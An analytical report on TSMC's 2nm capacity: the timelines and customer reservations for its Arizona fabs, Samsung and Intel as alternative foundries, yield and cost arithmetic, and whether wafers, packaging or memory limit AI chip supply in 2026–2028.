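The best clue to when the fourth fab will start production is a Commercial Times report that TrendForce summarized in March. The newspaper reported that TSMC had cut its American building time from about three years for the first fab to between one and a half and two years, and had brought forward the installation of mechanical and electrical systems at the third and fourth. If building takes two years from July 2026, and installing the machines and starting production takes up to another year, the fourth fab would start production by the middle of 2029. But site preparation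 comes before construction, and the second fab's structure stood for about a year before its machines arrived, so "around 2030" is a reasonable estimate.

TSMC also started early work on its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026. Until it or another packaging plant opens nearby, AI processors made in Phoenix have to be shipped elsewhere, mostly to Taiwan, for advanced packaging.

### What a customer can reserve in an unbuilt fab

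In March 2026 nobody could have ordered particular wafers from the fourth fab. It had no building or machines, and TSMC could still change the process. Customers probably had few, if any, designs for it, since a chip that enters volume production in 2030 would normally tape out in 2028 or 2029.

Customers could still tell TSMC roughly how many N2-family wafers they would want from Arizona around 2030, and TSMC could promise each of them a share. This would give them a place in the queue, but a contract for wafers would also have to specify a quantity, a delivery period, how the price is set, and what either side owes if it backs out.

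Such a contract is possible. A fab that starts 30,000 wafers a month, a round number for illustration, would sell about $10.8 billion of wafers a year at $30,000 each. Split equally among four customers, that is $2.7 billion a year each. Nvidia and Apple each spent more than $20 billion at TSMC in 2025, so they could afford that. It's unclear why they would commit four years early, for products they hadn't designed.

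TSMC had little need to demand it, because much of the cost of a new fab comes late. According to Downing (2026), in *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031*, TSMC's application for a tax break on a possible Texas campus puts the cost at $22.6 billion. That includes $14 billion for tools and equipment, most of it to be spent in 2030, the year before production starts. If the fourth Arizona fab has a similar budget and opens in 2030, TSMC will do most of its spending on machines in 2029. It has to order some machines earlier, but it could accept loose claims in 2026 and still have two years or so to find out which customers meant them. If too few did, it could leave the building empty for a while.

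The public evidence supports the claim that customers had a place in the queue, but not that they had contracted to buy capacity. TrendForce's account of the reservations mentions no quantity, price or deposit. *TSMC 2025 Fourth Quarter Earnings Conference* (Nenni, 2026) records Wei saying in January that TSMC's AI customers were all American and "ask a lot of support from the U.S." TSMC had just bought a second large plot in Phoenix, and Wei said it needed the land. So customers' requests for American capacity were strong enough to change TSMC's plans.

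AMD's December announcement is the clearest public statement by any of the four customers about 2nm chips in Arizona. It too describes a plan, with no quantity or starting date. The third fab should be the first in Arizona to make 2nm chips, so the announcement is more relevant to that fab than to the fourth.

One of the four may have signed a contract for the fourth fab without it becoming public, since TSMC doesn't publish its contracts. But "nearing full allocation" more likely meant that customers' requests added up to about as many wafers as TSMC expected the fab to make. Wei has said he doesn't believe the sum of such requests.

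### Why American customers want Arizona wafers

Wei quoted a 25–30% premium for Arizona in 2025. At 30%, a $30,000 wafer would cost $9,000 more there. That would add about $310 to each large AI processor and about $16 to each phone chip. Phone makers have more reason to hesitate, although Apple already buys N4 chips from Arizona in large numbers.

Tariffs are one reason to pay it. Section 232 of a 1962 trade law lets the US government tax imported chips if it considers them a threat to national security. In January 2026 the United States and Taiwan reached a trade agreement that links relief from these tariffs to building factories in the United States. Under the terms the Commerce Department published at the time, a Taiwanese company building an American fab can import up to 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity tariff-free during construction, and up to 1.5 times its capacity afterward.

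Suppose TSMC is building a fab for 30,000 wafers a month. During construction, it can import the equivalent of 75,000 a month tariff-free. When the fab opens, the allowance falls to 45,000, but the fab makes 30,000, so the tariff-free total is still 75,000. A chip designer may therefore benefit from TSMC's American fabs even if its own chips come from Taiwan. This makes tariffs a weak reason for a designer to book space in a particular fab, but a better reason for TSMC to plan American fabs before customers commit to buying the output.

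The risk of conflict over Taiwan is a stronger reason for a customer to want chips made in Arizona. China claims the island and has not ruled out using force, and a war or blockade could stop TSMC's exports. The Economic Daily News cited unnamed observers who gave this as the four companies' motive. TSMC told investors more gently that customers "value some geographic flexibility".

The insurance isn't expensive, since a customer that gets a fifth of its wafers from Arizona at a 30% premium pays 6% more for wafers overall. But the protection is incomplete. TSMC develops its processes in Taiwan and uses them there first, so Arizona will get N2 years after Taiwan did. A customer whose Arizona chips still go to Taiwan for packaging would also be little better off in a blockade, so the planned packaging plant could matter as much to an AI chip designer as another fab.

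Some customers may simply need more chips, and will take them from Arizona if TSMC's Taiwanese fabs are full and its American ones have room.

### What the American fabs cost TSMC

TSMC reports how much its new overseas fabs reduce its gross margin, the share of revenue left after manufacturing costs, but not the cost of an Arizona wafer. In January and July it expected a reduction of 2 to 3 percentage points at first and 3 to 4 later. In October finance chief Wendell Huang put the 2026 reduction at close to 2 points, according to the transcript 张 published, and still expected it to widen to 3 to 4 over the next few years. These figures include the fabs in Japan and Germany.

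If TSMC's revenue grows 44% in 2026, as the company forecasts, it will reach about $176 billion. Two points of that would be $3.5 billion a year, and 3 to 4 points would be $5.3–7.1 billion.

The reduction in TSMC's overall margin equals the overseas fabs' share of revenue multiplied by the gap between their margin and that of the fabs in Taiwan, so the expected increase in the reduction doesn't mean that American production is becoming less efficient. If the overseas fabs brought in 10% of revenue, for example, a 2-point reduction would imply a gap of 20 points. With the same gap, the reduction would grow to 3 points at 15% of revenue and 4 points at 20%. Huang similarly explained that more American fabs will be starting up.

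Costs seem to improve as a fab matures. TrendForce relayed a Commercial Times report that TSMC Arizona had an early loss of NT$14.3 billion, about $450 million. By July 2026 the first fab was contributing to profits, according to Chen. TSMC can also afford the extra expense. Its gross margin was 66.4% in the third quarter, and it expected the start of 2nm production, all of it in Taiwan, to reduce that margin by 3 to 4 percentage points in the second half of the year, a larger reduction than from all the overseas fabs together.

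### What TSMC has added since March 2026

In July TSMC said it would invest another $100 billion in Arizona, for a total of $265 billion. The money is for 2nm and more advanced fabs and for packaging plants. The Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) credited the January trade agreement. Wei credited demand from American customers and support from those customers and from governments. The department had a deal to promote and Wei was speaking to investors, so each had a reason to stress one cause. Both causes probably mattered.

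Accounts differ on what the new money will build. City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* describes four more fabs, and Focus Taiwan's *TSMC announces additional US$100 billion investment in Arizona* (2026) four wafer fabs plus packaging plants. Wei told analysts there would probably be "four or more", and confirmed when asked that this included packaging.

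The Commerce Department counts 12 facilities, four of them new. The other eight match TSMC's earlier plan for six fabs and two packaging plants. The site will have ten wafer fabs if all four additions are fabs, and fewer if Wei's answer was right and TSMC stops at four.

Wei has said the schedule depends on the market, and the last of these buildings is probably many years away. Spending $265 billion would take more than ten years at $25 billion a year, which is a third of what analysts on average expect TSMC to spend worldwide in 2027.

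Reports of the total investment conflicted in December. At the groundbreaking for the fifth fab on December 4, President Trump put it at $365 billion. *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment* (Stimson, 2026) and Deutscher's article both reported that Wei had announced a further $100 billion. A White House release the next day also gave $365 billion, according to *Trump breaks ground on TSMC chipmaking expansion in Arizona* (EconoTimes, 2026). But TSMC told Reuters that the total was still $265 billion and already included the $100 billion from July, according to GeekRadar. TSMC's figure is the one to use because the company is spending the money. The others probably counted the July pledge twice.

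In October Wei confirmed for the first time that TSMC was evaluating American sites outside Arizona, including in Texas, where it had sent a team. This evaluation is separate from TSMC's talks with Elon Musk's Terafab project. On November 23 TSMC applied for a tax break on a campus of more than 3,200 acres in Brazos County, according to *台積電向德州遞租稅優惠申請 擬投資7100億設新晶圓廠* (謝, 2026). It plans to make 2nm or more advanced chips there from 2031. The $22.6 billion budget is close to the $22 billion average for the 12 Arizona facilities, so it would probably pay for one fab, though the site has room for several.

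The state estimates that the tax break would save TSMC $354.1 million, according to GeekRadar's *Why a Texas school district has a say* (2026). That is less than 2% of the project's cost and unlikely to determine TSMC's decision by itself. KXXV's *Texas comptroller backs TSMC bid for state incentive* (2026) reported that the state comptroller supported the application and that the local school district would hold a hearing on December 10. TSMC says the plan is not final.

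In *TSMC considers Texas for new $22B plant as Arizona waits in wings*, Mencinger (2026) described Arizona as "on the back burner" for further expansion. That description can only apply to fabs beyond the current plan, because TSMC broke ground on another Arizona fab six days later.

These additions make a sold-out fourth fab less important to customers. A company that couldn't get space there in March 2026 can now ask for it in the fifth, in the fabs TSMC added in July, or perhaps in Texas. It may have to wait until after 2030, but that may not matter for a chip it hasn't designed yet.

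### Will 30% of the most advanced capacity be in the United States by 2030?

The forecast of a 70/30 split between Taiwan and the United States by 2030 came from unnamed investors in the Economic Daily News article. TSMC's own statement gives no date. In January, the company's head of investor relations repeated that around 30% of capacity for 2nm and more advanced processes would be in Arizona once the whole site was complete. The analyst had asked when that would be, and Wei replied that TSMC was speeding up in Arizona but adding most of its capacity in Taiwan, and didn't give a year.

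TSMC's construction plans give little support to the 30% figure. In October Wei said the company would build 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years, and five or six plants overseas. The overseas plants make up 28–32% of the total, but some of them are outside the United States, some won't make 2nm chips, and all of TSMC's existing 2nm capacity is in Taiwan.

A rough calculation, assuming each Arizona fab can start 30,000 wafers a month at full output, shows how much would have to go right. That size is plausible because five fab phases in Taiwan were due to reach about 100,000 between them by the end of 2026, while still ramping up. Estimates of total 2nm capacity in 2028 run from 200,000 to almost 290,000 wafers a month, nearly all of it in Taiwan. Two more years of building, including A14 lines, could easily take Taiwan to 300,000 by the end of 2030.

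| Arizona fabs at full output by the end of 2030 | Arizona wafers a month | Taiwan wafers a month | US share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 30,000 | 300,000 | 9% |
| Third and fourth | 60,000 | 300,000 | 17% |
| Third, fourth and fifth | 90,000 | 300,000 | 23% |
| Third, fourth and fifth | 90,000 | 200,000 | 31% |

The third fab could well be at full output by then. The fourth would probably still be ramping up if it opens around 2030. On Wei's usual timetable, the fifth would reach full output between the end of 2029 and the end of 2031. A US share of 10–20% therefore seems more likely, and the share would not reach 30% until some years into the 2030s.

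Bigger fabs would help Arizona reach 30% of the combined total. With Taiwan at 300,000 wafers a month, Arizona would need about 129,000, or 43,000 from each of the three fabs. Weak demand could also raise the share to 30% if TSMC stopped expanding in Taiwan but finished its American fabs to keep its tariff relief. In that case the fourth fab would probably have plenty of room for new customers.

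## Whether other chipmakers can take the orders

Samsung would not necessarily get the 2nm orders TSMC had to refuse. Intel has a comparable process, customers need years to move a design, and Samsung now expects to run short of capacity itself. Many readers of the March 2026 reports concluded that the orders would go to Samsung because TSMC was full and they believed only Samsung could also make 2nm chips. Wccftech's *TSMC Can’t Keep Up With AI Demand* described Samsung's process in its headline as the world's only alternative.

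### Intel and Rapidus as alternatives

Intel's 18A process belongs to the same generation as TSMC's N2. It uses nanosheet transistors and, like A16, puts power lines on the back of the wafer. In April Nenni hoped that Samsung's process and 18A-P, an improved version of 18A, would be "viable" alternatives to N2. But Intel was then using 18A mostly for its own processors, so Samsung was a much more realistic alternative for outside customers.

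On November 18, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, told a conference in Texas that the company had signed its first outside 18A customer. Stan (2026) reports in *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer* that the unnamed company will use 18A-P, which entered risk production in June. Intel hasn't disclosed the size of the order or when production will start. The Japanese chip designer Socionext had already said in August that it would develop chips on 18A-P, and Intel didn't explain how the new deal differs. Perhaps the new customer has committed to buying wafers, while Socionext has so far committed only to designing chips.

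Tan also said that 18A's yield was "now at 70%". Rojas (2026) pointed out in *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process* that Tan didn't specify which measure of yield he meant. Without a chip size, the figure can't show whether Intel is ahead of Samsung.

On the same day, Microsoft announced a deal to use Intel's packaging technology for chips it designs, which doesn't move any 2nm wafers away from TSMC. 박 (2026), in *인텔, 18A-P 첫 외부 고객 확보…파운드리 재건 신호탄?*, confirmed that this deal is separate from the 18A-P contract. In June TweakTown relayed reports that Google had ordered 3 million TPUs, its own AI processors, from Intel for 2028, though that order could be for packaging rather than wafers. It also mentioned reports that Apple might use 18A-P for its M7 chip in 2027. Neither Apple nor Intel has confirmed this.

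Intel's next process, 14A, will probably come too late. *TSMC's 2nm lead widens, Intel 14A slips beyond 2030* (Chang, 2026) cites the DIGITIMES analyst Luke Lin, who thought investors' expectations for several chipmakers had run ahead of their progress. Lin may be too pessimistic, but even if 14A arrived a year or two earlier than the title says, it would do little for a customer short of wafers in 2028.

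Rapidus, a Japanese startup with government backing, plans to start mass-producing 2nm chips in 2027. Nenni listed it as a "maybe" among the alternatives. If it meets that date and takes the one to two years that C.C. Wei allows to ramp up production, it will reach full output in 2028 or 2029. Rapidus could suit a company that needs a few thousand wafers, but Apple or Nvidia would take a big risk by giving an important product to a manufacturer with no record of volume production.

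### What it takes to move a design

A company moving a chip from TSMC to Samsung can keep most of the code that describes what the chip does. But it has to redo the layout for Samsung's design rules and then recheck the timing of the whole chip, because signals will take different times to cross the new wires.

Most chips also contain circuit blocks that the designer licenses from companies such as Cadence and Synopsys, including those that connect the chip to memory and to other chips. The supplier has to adapt many of these blocks to each process. If a block doesn't exist for Samsung's process, the customer has to wait for it or pay someone to develop it, and a cautious customer will want to see it working on a test chip before using it.

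The customer then tapes out the design, the foundry makes new masks and sample chips, and the customer has to qualify the samples by running them for long periods under heat and high voltage. A cloud company or carmaker then repeats some of this testing on the finished product. If the new layout takes 12 to 18 months and volume production starts a year after tape-out, a company that turned to Samsung in April 2026 would receive its first large shipments between April and October 2028.

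Samsung's 2026 sales therefore can't show whether it gained new 2nm customers because of the March shortage. The reported talks with AMD, Google and Amazon concern chips for about 2028, which is roughly when such customers should appear in its sales. Those chips are new generations, so the companies can design them for Samsung from the start instead of converting finished TSMC designs.

Many TSMC customers can more easily use another TSMC process than switch to another chipmaker, so some of the orders that TSMC can't fill at 2nm will stay with the company. Nenni noted that a 5nm TSMC design is simpler to move to TSMC's 3nm process than to Samsung's 4nm, and much simpler to move there than to Samsung's 3nm or 2nm. A company that can't get 2nm wafers may likewise stay on TSMC's 3nm, as Nvidia reportedly plans to do for parts of Feynman.

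However, 3nm capacity is also short. According to Voltgrid News' *Samsung 2nm Reportedly Eyed for Graviton 6, Axion 3 Orders From 2028* (2026), the Korean outlet Economy Tribune cited brokers' estimates that TSMC would fall about 600,000 3nm wafers short of demand in 2026. That shortfall averages 50,000 wafers a month, equal to the planned initial capacity of Samsung's new Texas fab.

### When a cheaper wafer doesn't make a cheaper chip

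Customers pay for whole wafers but can sell only the chips that work. For a wafer with price P, N chips and yield Y, the wafer cost of each good chip is P/(NY). A foundry that charges a third less per wafer therefore offers no saving per good chip if its yield is also a third lower.

Suppose TSMC charges $30,000 for a 2nm wafer and has 0.1 flaws per square centimeter, as in earlier sections. Suppose also that Samsung charges $20,000 and gets a 60% yield on a phone chip of 100 square millimeters. The $20,000 is an assumption, and 60% is close to the yield most often reported for Samsung. The same random-flaw model then gives the yield on an AI processor of 800 square millimeters.

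| | TSMC | Samsung |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer price | $30,000 | $20,000 |
| Phone chip yield | 90% | 60% |
| Good phone chips per wafer | 579 | 384 |
| Wafer cost per good phone chip | $52 | $52 |
| Large AI processor yield | 45% | 1.7% |
| Good AI processors per wafer | about 29 | about 1 |
| Wafer cost per good AI processor | about $1,030 | about $18,600 |

The phone chip costs the same at Samsung as at TSMC, even with Samsung's discount. The AI processor costs 18 times as much at Samsung as at TSMC because it has eight times the area of the phone chip. It works only if all eight phone-chip-sized areas are free of flaws, and at Samsung the probability of that is 0.6⁸, or about 1.7%.

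The real gap for large chips is probably much smaller. Press reports of Samsung's yield don't give the chip's size. If the 60% was for a 200-square-millimeter chip, Samsung's cost per large processor would fall to about $2,400. Designers can also make many flawed chips usable, or build the processor from several smaller ones. Under some contracts, customers pay only for working chips, so the foundry bears the cost of a poor yield.

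The customer also has to pay for the move. If the new layout, licensed blocks and masks cost, for illustration, $200 million, a company selling 20 million phone chips would pay an extra $10 per chip. Samsung would have to cut its wafer price by another $3,840 to offset that. A company selling 100,000 AI processors would pay an extra $2,000 per processor.

In a shortage, though, a customer's only alternative to a Samsung chip may be no chip at all. A phone company that can't get enough TSMC wafers would rather pay $62 per chip than have no phones to sell. So Samsung can win orders without matching TSMC's costs, but it may have trouble keeping them once TSMC has spare capacity. The arithmetic also suggests that phone chips, car chips and server processors built from smaller pieces are more likely to move to Samsung than Nvidia's biggest processors are.

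### Samsung's yield

Samsung has been mass-producing chips on its first 2nm process since 2025, but it hasn't published a yield. In June 2025, Design & Reuse reported yields of about 40% for Samsung and above 60% for TSMC. By November, TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Hits 55–60% 2nm Yields* (2025) had cited an estimate of 55–60% from the Korean newspaper Chosun Daily.

Samsung's reported 2nm yield had hardly changed a year later. In November 2026 the figure being reported was 60%, which Voltgrid News traced to a Wccftech article that cited Wccftech's own earlier report. Sohail, also writing for Wccftech, had passed on a Korean report that the yield might fall to 40%. Either Samsung made little progress in a year, or journalists were repeating an old number. *Samsung Foundry nears full utilization, but 2nm yields remain a hurdle* (Wang, 2026) suggests that yield was still a problem in August,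 so the slow progress may be real.

### The Texas fab reported full before it opened

Samsung's best-documented 2nm customer is Tesla. *Samsung to Compete Against TSMC for Cutting-Edge 2-nm Process Chip Fabrication* (Jin and Yang, 2026) notes that Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract in 2025. The chips will come from a new fab in Taylor, Texas, where Samsung plans to start volume production in 2027. Tesla signed months before the March reports, so the contract doesn't show that those reports were right about where orders would go.

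TrendForce's *Samsung Taylor Fab Reportedly Fully Booked for 2nm by Tesla, Broadcom, Arm* (September 9, 2026) relayed a claim much like the one about TSMC in Arizona. The Korean newspaper Munhwa Ilbo, citing industry sources, reported that customers had booked all the 2nm production at Samsung's first Taylor fab before it opened. The orders were for Tesla's AI5 and AI6 chips, Broadcom's communications chips and Arm's chips for smart devices. The fab's initial capacity would be 50,000 wafers a month.

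The claim that Samsung's US fab was full deserves some of the same doubts as the Arizona claim. Six weeks later, Liang (2026), in *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error*, was still calling Broadcom's orders "potential". If Broadcom had not yet signed, the fab was full only if Samsung counted wafers that customers had asked for but not ordered. The claim has a stronger basis than the Arizona one, though, because Samsung had built the fab and had a large signed contract with one of the customers.

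Tesla's $16.5 billion contract with Samsung would buy 825,000 wafers at $20,000 each. The contract runs to the end of 2033. Over seven years of production, Tesla would take about 9,800 wafers a month, or a fifth of the fab's initial capacity. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said when the contract was announced that the actual amount would probably be several times larger. If so, Tesla could fill most of the fab, but Samsung would be relying on its customer's forecast for much of that demand.

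### Who else has ordered, and who is still talking

According to Voltgrid News, Samsung said in its October 29 results that its new orders centered on 2nm chips for high-performance computing and included some from major cloud companies, which it didn't name. A day later, Chen (2026), in *Samsung secures Faraday 2nm ASIC order, broadening AI and HPC footprint*, reported an order from Faraday, a Taiwanese company that designs specialized chips for others.

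Chen (2026) reported in *Samsung foundry to double 2nm design wins in 2026 on Broadcom talks* that Samsung also expected to win more than twice as many 2nm projects in 2026 as in 2025. Farooqui (2026) reported in *Samsung expects to quadruple its the foundry customers by 2029* that Samsung forecast it will have four times as many foundry customers by 2029. Like a count of tape-outs, these forecasts don't indicate the number of wafers.

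A customer might move only a small part of its work to another chipmaker. According to The Information, Google was discussing having Samsung make the input/output die of a future TPU called Icefish. This die is a separate chip that handles data going into and out of the processor. TechNews' *消息指台積電持續生產 Google TPU 邏輯核心，三星 2 奈米則代工元件* (2026) reports that TSMC would keep making the core that does the calculations. The move would free some TSMC capacity, but Google would still need TSMC for every Icefish.

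A larger move would involve server processors. On November 29, Economy Tribune, citing unnamed sources, named Samsung as a candidate to make some of Amazon's Graviton 6 and Google's Axion 3 chips, with volume orders from 2028. *TSMC’s 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key* (Lee, 2026) covered the same story only three days later, so it may well rest on the same sources and is weak confirmation. None of the three companies has confirmed any talks, and Wccftech expected TSMC to make the first batches.

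Both companies have a plausible reason to look for a second supplier. Economy Tribune cited a TrendForce forecast that AI servers will go from about one CPU for every eight AI processors to one for every one or two. If that happens, cloud companies will need several times as many CPUs, while AI processors take up more and more of TSMC's capacity.

AMD and Qualcomm, two of the four companies that had supposedly secured TSMC's 2nm capacity, have also reportedly held talks with Samsung. Korean media reported Qualcomm's talks in January, two months before the Korea Herald's article, so the article can't have prompted them. Customers with large TSMC bookings evidently still look for more capacity or a better bargaining position.

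| Foundry | Customer | Product | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | Tesla | AI6 and other chips | contract signed in 2025 |
| Samsung | Faraday | 2nm chip for cloud AI | DIGITIMES reports a secured order |
| Samsung | unnamed cloud companies | 2nm computing chips | orders announced by Samsung, no volumes |
| Samsung | Broadcom | communications chips | talks confirmed; reported order uncertain |
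| Samsung | Arm | chips for smart devices | reported order |
| Samsung | AMD, Google, Amazon | CPUs; TPU component | reported talks or candidates |
| Samsung | Qualcomm | 2nm chips | reported talks |
| Intel | unnamed company | 18A-P chips | contract signed in November 2026 |
| Intel | Socionext | 18A-P chips | announced in August 2026 |
| Intel | Apple | Mac chips | unconfirmed reports |

### Samsung is running out of room too

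The case for Samsung in March depended on its having spare capacity, which it may not have for long. Samsung said on its October earnings call that demand would exceed its capacity on every process below 8nm in 2027 (Chen, 2026, *Samsung's own memory unit pushes its foundry toward a 2027 capacity crunch*). It expects those lines to run at over 100% utilization, which is possible because a foundry can sometimes process more wafers than its machines are rated for.

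Customers turning away from TSMC account for only part of the demand for Samsung's foundry. Samsung's memory division also buys base dies, the logic chips at the bottom of stacks of high-bandwidth memory, from the foundry. The foundry can't sell the wafers it uses for these to AMD or Google. Most of the demand for base dies probably falls on Samsung's 4nm lines, though Voltgrid News also mentioned a 2nm base die that Samsung is reportedly developing for Meta.

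Samsung can't add much capacity quickly either. It plans to begin building a second Taylor fab by the end of 2026 but doesn't expect mass production there until 2030, according to TrendForce's summary of the Munhwa Ilbo report. That would be after the shortage described in March is expected to end.

TSMC's customers have already helped Samsung in other ways. Moon cited a Reuters report that Samsung had raised prices by up to 15% on some new orders for its 4nm, 5nm and 8nm processes. Kim Rok-ho, an analyst at Hana Securities, thought the most important thing was that Samsung could charge more "and still get the order".

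Samsung's share of the foundry market nevertheless fell from 7.7% in the first quarter of 2025 to 5.9% in the second quarter of 2026. Its revenue rose 1.8% in the latter quarter, but the market grew faster. The fall shows that the shortage hadn't shifted business from TSMC to Samsung overall, but it is weak evidence about Samsung's prospects in 2028 because its Taylor fab wasn't producing yet.

### TSMC's talks about Terafab

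Elon Musk wants his companies to have their own chip plant in Texas, called Terafab, for cars, robots and AI data centers in space. Intel said in April that it would take part. In October, Wei said TSMC was also in talks. *TSMC breaks silence on Musk's Terafab* (Chen, 2026) described this as the first public acknowledgment by either side.

박 reported that Wei was open to different forms of ownership and cooperation, but insisted that TSMC run the fab. Musk had said a week earlier that his companies would build and operate Terafab themselves, though TSMC could sublet part of it. He also wants to modify the machines and build some of his own. People in the industry told 박 that chipmakers fear this could expose their manufacturing secrets and help a customer become a competitor.

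Seyfferth (2026), in *Musk könnte TSMC laut Digitimes doch die Terafab betreiben lassen*, relayed a DIGITIMES report that Musk might now let TSMC build and run the Terafab after all, but nothing is settled.

If TSMC does run Terafab, the plant will add to TSMC's capacity rather than provide an alternative to it. TSMC might like the arrangement because Musk's companies could pay for the building and carry some of the risk that demand disappears. The plant wouldn't help much in 2028, though, because on Wei's usual timetable, a fab started in late 2026 would open between late 2028 and late 2029 and then need another year or two to ramp up.

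### How much of the overflow has moved

Very little of TSMC's 2nm overflow had moved to other foundries by early December 2026. Of the customers named in the table, only Tesla has a signed 2nm contract of known value, and it predates the March reports. Samsung and Intel have announced contracts since those reports that could be important, but the companies haven't published volumes. None of the four companies on the Korea Herald's list has confirmed a 2nm order with another foundry.

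More orders could move to Samsung by 2028, but it is too small to take them all. At the lower of the estimates given earlier, TSMC could start 200,000 2nm wafers a month that year. If customers want 30–50% more than that, as an analyst assumed in July for 3nm and newer processes, they would be short by 60,000–100,000 wafers a month. The 50,000 wafers a month from Samsung's Taylor fab would yield as many good phone-sized chips as about 33,000 of TSMC's, using the yields in the cost example. That would cover between a third and a little over half of the shortfall, even if Samsung gave the whole fab to customers TSMC had turned away.

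Tesla will take part of the capacity at Samsung's fab in Taylor, Texas, and large AI processors would have a lower yield there than the one reported for Samsung. Samsung's 2nm lines in South Korea and Intel's fabs could add capacity. Improving the yield at Taylor would increase supply soonest, since Samsung would get more chips from a fab it has already built.

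## Whether 2nm wafers are what limits AI computing

A shortage of 2nm wafers can't have held back AI computing much in 2026, because nearly all the AI processors sold that year use older processes. It could start to matter in 2027 and is more likely to matter in 2028, depending on how quickly AI chips move to 2nm and whether memory makers can keep up.

### What makes one input the limit

An input is a binding constraint if a little more of it would raise output while the supply of everything else stays the same. Suppose the supply of each input is enough for this many AI accelerators, the processors that do most of the work in AI data centers:

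| Input | Enough for |
|---|---|
| Logic wafers | 120,000 accelerators |
| Advanced packaging | 110,000 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 100,000 |
| Data center power | 130,000 |

Only 100,000 accelerators can go into service, because memory runs out first. Having 10% more wafers would not raise that number, but 10% more memory would raise it to 110,000, after which packaging would be the limit.

An input can be sold out without being what limits production. If a packaging company knows there is only enough memory for 100,000 accelerators, it may build only enough capacity to package that many. Its lines would then be full, but adding packaging capacity wouldn't produce more accelerators.

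### Most AI chips of 2026 and 2027 use 3nm

The research firm SemiAnalysis lists the process each major accelerator uses in Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*. Most of the new ones use TSMC's N3, its 3nm process:

| Company | Accelerator | TSMC process |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Blackwell | 4NP, a version of 5nm |
| Nvidia | Rubin | N3 |
| Google | TPU v7 and v8 | N3 |
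| Amazon | Trainium3 | N3 |
| AMD | MI350X | N3 |
| AMD | MI400 series | N2 for the computing part, N3 for the rest |

Chiam and colleagues expected Nvidia to ship more Blackwell than Rubin chips in 2026, which would mean that much of that year's new computing came from a process two generations behind 2nm. Nvidia's Vera CPU, which works alongside Rubin, also uses N3, as do Nvidia's newest networking chips. Only AMD's MI400 series needs 2nm wafers, and only for some of its parts.

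Broadcom's warning in March 2026 is consistent with this. Reuters' *Broadcom flags supply constraints, says TSMC capacity a bottleneck* (2026) quoted Natarajan Ramachandran, a product marketing director, as saying that TSMC was hitting its limits and that a few years earlier he would have called its capacity "infinite". He spoke on March 24, a day after the Economic Daily News reported that 2nm was full through 2028, so readers could easily have connected the two. But TrendForce noted that TSMC makes the Google TPUs that Broadcom helps design on 3nm, so his remark is only weak evidence of a 2nm shortage, though it is good evidence that TSMC is short of capacity.

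### How short 3nm is

TSMC could start 160,000–175,000 3nm wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026 and still couldn't meet demand, according to supply-chain sources cited in TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026). The sources expected TSMC to raise 3nm prices by up to 15% in the second half of the year.

In March 2026, Code Mastery Centre's blog post *TSMC's 3nm Chip Dilemma* put the wait for 3nm wafers at 52 to 78 weeks, a figure it credited to a firm called Silicon Analysts. The lower end fits Tsai's report that the wait had passed a year by June. The upper end has little support elsewhere, but Culpium cited bank analysts who thought 3nm was sold out well into 2027, which would mean a wait of about that length.

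AI chips used a small share of TSMC's advanced wafers until recently. *AI chip supply chain constraints*, by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used about 12% of the world's 3nm-to-5nm wafers for AI chips in 2025. If they needed more, they could outbid the makers of phone and PC chips. Epoch therefore considered wafers a "softer constraint" than memory or packaging, where AI already used almost all of the supply.

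That cushion is disappearing at 3nm. Chiam and colleagues estimated that AI would take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, including CPUs and networking chips. A simple calculation shows what this does to AI companies' room to grow. If AI has a share s of the wafers, taking all the rest would multiply its supply by 1/s:

| Year | Wafers counted | AI's share | Most AI could gain by taking the rest |
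|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3nm to 5nm | 12% | about 730% |
| 2026 | 3nm | 60% | about 67% |
| 2027 | 3nm | 86% | about 16% |

The 2025 estimate covers more processes and fewer kinds of AI chip, so the fall is probably less steep than it looks. But by 2027, even if 3nm phone and PC chips disappeared completely, AI would get only another sixth. Beyond that, AI's supply of 3nm wafers could grow only if TSMC made more of them.

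Chiam and colleagues also estimated how many accelerators TSMC could make if phone companies gave up some of their 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026. Moving a quarter of them to AI would be enough for about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more TPU v7s, provided customers could also get the memory and packaging. If TSMC makes about 2 million N3 wafers a year, as TechNode's figures imply, this would increase AI's share of them by only about 9%.

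Besides the second Arizona fab, TSMC is building two 3nm fabs in Tainan and one in Japan. The Tainan fabs are due to start volume production in the first half of 2027 and the first half of 2028, and the Japanese fab is due in 2028. 张 reports that TSMC said it was building the second Tainan fab because of strong customer demand.

Until those fabs open, TSMC is relying mainly on converting 5nm machines, and its results suggest this is working. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, 3nm's share of wafer revenue rose from 30% to 33%, while 5nm's fell from 33% to 28%. If wafer revenue grew as fast as TSMC's total revenue, 3nm sales rose by about 28% in one quarter and 5nm sales barely changed. Even if TSMC had already raised every 3nm price by the full 15%, it must have sold at least 11% more 3nm wafers.

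TSMC can convert only some of its 5nm machines to 3nm because it needs the rest to make Nvidia's Blackwell chips. It can convert them faster as Nvidia's customers switch to Rubin, but much of the added 3nm output will then replace 5nm wafers that were already going into AI chips.

### Whether packaging or memory is scarcer

CoWoS packaging puts the processor and its memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring called an interposer. Ordinary packages can't fit enough connections between them. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the main bottleneck from late 2024 to early 2025.

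TSMC has since expanded CoWoS capacity quickly. Epoch AI estimated it at 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* cites a TrendForce forecast of 120,000–140,000 by the end of 2026, about nine times the 2023 level. TrendForce also expected the gap between supply and demand to narrow from about 20% to 10% over the year.

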